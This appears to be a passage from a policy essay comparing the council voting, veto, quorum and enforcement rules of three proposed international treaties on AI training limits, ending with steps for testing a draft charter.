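Suppose the agency refuses a run of 5 × 10²³ operations and the host state wants it to go ahead. The book treaty allows appeals against excessive delay but not against a refusal. If the host sits on the council, it has one vote, and no rule stops it from voting on its own case. If the host lets the run start anyway, a majority can find a violation, require the host to give up AI hardware and call for sanctions.

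The host has more power over inspections than its single vote gives it. A majority can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours, but both the host and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The agency has to maintain lists of acceptable inspectors with member states, which should prevent some disputes. If the host has not accepted enough names beforehand, though, it can hold up the inspection by rejecting the team, a veto that does not appear in the voting rules.

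The host could not easily leave the book treaty, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a veto can prevent a run from starting, but it can also prevent a run from being paused. Suppose China is the host. An American inspector can refuse permission before the run, and China cannot overturn the refusal. Once an approved run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if the model behaves worryingly, but China can veto that order.

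China could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement, since both need consensus. But the agreement lets any party with credible evidence of a serious violation take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior approval. These can include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. A deadlocked council could therefore make unilateral force more likely, which is a serious drawback of the veto.

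A host such as France would initially have no vote on that council. It could send recommendations and might join discussions, but the United States and China could amend the agreement without its consent.

In Intelsat for AGI, members need the project's approval to train their own model above 10²⁷ operations. This approval is also missing from the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve its own run and refuse Japan's. If Japan went ahead anyway, enforcement would be a major decision and would need two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so Japan and three others could block it. The United States could block enforcement against itself without any allies.

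### When members stay away

The book treaty's quorum of ten lets a minority win by boycotting a vote that it would lose. If nine members favour a stricter limit and six oppose it, the limit passes when everyone votes, but the six can block it by staying away, because only nine members then attend. The five permanent members need one elected member to join such a boycott, since the ten elected members make a quorum without them.

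Opponents can help a proposal pass by attending, because they count toward the quorum. Suppose six members support a proposal, four oppose it and five are away. If the four attend and vote no, they complete the quorum and lose. If even one of them leaves, the council cannot decide, unless the agency checks the quorum only when the meeting opens. The book treaty does not settle this either.

Its wording also leaves the meaning of "majority" uncertain in some cases. The rule that applies after the 24-hour search for consensus counts only members present and voting. The article on challenge inspections requires a majority of the council, which could mean eight of its fifteen members. If ten members attend and vote, six votes may be enough to raise a limit but not to inspect a suspicious data centre.

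Requiring a fixed number of yes votes would prevent a small meeting from loosening the rules. If raising a limit took yes votes from ten of the fifteen members, low attendance could block the change but not help it pass. For inspections, the charter could allow a second meeting, with a quorum of eight, 48 hours after a failed one.

The two-member council designed by Scher and colleagues has no quorum rule. If the United States stays away, its absence probably prevents consensus, but China could argue that every member present agrees. A similar absence mattered in 1950, when the UN Security Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed the resolution, was boycotting the Council. A two-member council should specify that consensus requires both members' explicit consent.

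Absence has less predictable effects in Intelsat for AGI. When every share carries a vote, the United States has 52% of the votes, so it can make every ordinary decision alone and block every major one. If "majority" means a majority of votes cast, however, the other members can make ordinary decisions while the United States is absent. If members with 22% of the votes are absent instead, the United States has 52 of the remaining 78 votes, which is exactly two-thirds.

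Unsold shares raise the same problem. Suppose that the project has just begun, nobody has bought any of the 23%, and the shares reserved for countries in good standing carry no votes. Two-thirds then has two possible meanings:

- If only the founders' 67 votes count, the United States has 78% and meets the requirement alone. It continues to do so until other countries have bought more than 11 of the 23 points. Sales to companies make no difference, because companies cannot vote.
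- If the total is all 100 shares, the founders' 67 votes are barely enough. Any founder with more than about a third of one per cent can then block a major decision.

The separate requirement that six founders agree would still restrain the United States under either reading, but the draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix leaves it out. Without it, once other countries had bought all the shares on offer, and if the reserved shares carried votes, the eight smaller founders could not block anything even by voting together, because everyone else would have 85% of the votes. The requirement would let any four of them block a decision, even though four average-sized shares would carry only 7.5% of the votes.

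The appendix also omits the main proposal's kill switches and its plan to encrypt the project's models so that only six founders together could unlock them. The appendix is a plain-English sketch, so these may be oversights. But all three omissions favour the United States, and governments would sign the treaty text, not the explanation that precedes it.

### Why the drafters chose these rules

According to *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the book treaty's dispute procedures and its council's remedies follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's 24-hour search for consensus also resembles the rule for the Convention's conference of member states. If consensus fails, the conference needs two-thirds of those present and voting, while the treaty requires only a simple majority. The drafters do not seem to explain why they lowered the threshold.

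Scher and colleagues defend their veto mainly by pointing to the power of the United States and China. They argue that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that each will join only if it serves its interests. They add that a small council can change the rules quickly as AI develops, and that pressure on one government is not enough to relax the agreement because both must consent.

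Neither version explains why MIRI moved from majority voting to a veto within a few months. The most likely reason is that the two drafts were written for different political situations. In the book treaty, governments around the world have recognised the danger and built a common agency. The later agreement starts with two rivals that do not trust each other, and each keeps its own inspectors and intelligence services. A veto is probably necessary to get both to join.

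MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) supports this reading. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. It also describes a scenario in which either the US or the Chinese government is fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only serious doubts. A government with doubts is unlikely to let thirteen other countries outvote it.

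The essay partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. An invading army is easier to recognise than a dangerous training run, and alliances last only as long as their members see a common threat. If one government stopped believing in the danger, it could block new restrictions and inspections, but it could not raise the training limit alone if any increase needs both countries' explicit approval.

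Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks Washington would not accept less and that the most likely alternative is American domination without formal limits. Major decisions would require a supermajority, which is meant to keep one country from controlling superintelligence. The other founders would have some leverage in negotiations because several supply equipment or parts needed to make advanced chips. The proposed treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

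American control of everyday decisions is a bad deal for the other members here because it includes licensing large training runs. The author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make AI safe than he expected.

MIRI's veto is easier to defend if the alternative is no agreement with China. If both powers would accept a council of fifteen, the book treaty has the better structure, provided that loosening a limit takes at least ten votes and emergency limits do not lapse by default. Those changes should be made before anyone signs, because changing the voting procedures later would require an amendment under *Article XIV*, which any one party could reject.

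### How to test a draft charter

1. List every decision the body can make, including budgets, appointments, inspections and amendments. Next to each, write what happens if the body does not decide.
2. Write down how many votes each decision needs, and whether the charter counts them out of all members, those present or those voting. If two clauses conflict, test both.
3. Find every member and likely alliance that can approve, block or delay a decision alone. Include people without a vote, such as a director who controls the agenda or a host that must approve inspectors.
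4. Repeat the count with the largest member absent, and then with just enough absences to break the quorum.
5. Restore the bare quorum and let most of those present abstain.

A spreadsheet can cover every possible result in a body with fifteen equal votes, because there are only 816 combinations of yes votes, no votes, abstentions and absences. Under the book treaty's present-and-voting rule, a proposal passes in 277 of them, and in 161 of those it has fewer than eight yes votes. In the most extreme case, ten members attend, nine abstain, and one yes vote is enough to raise the training limit for every country in the treaty.
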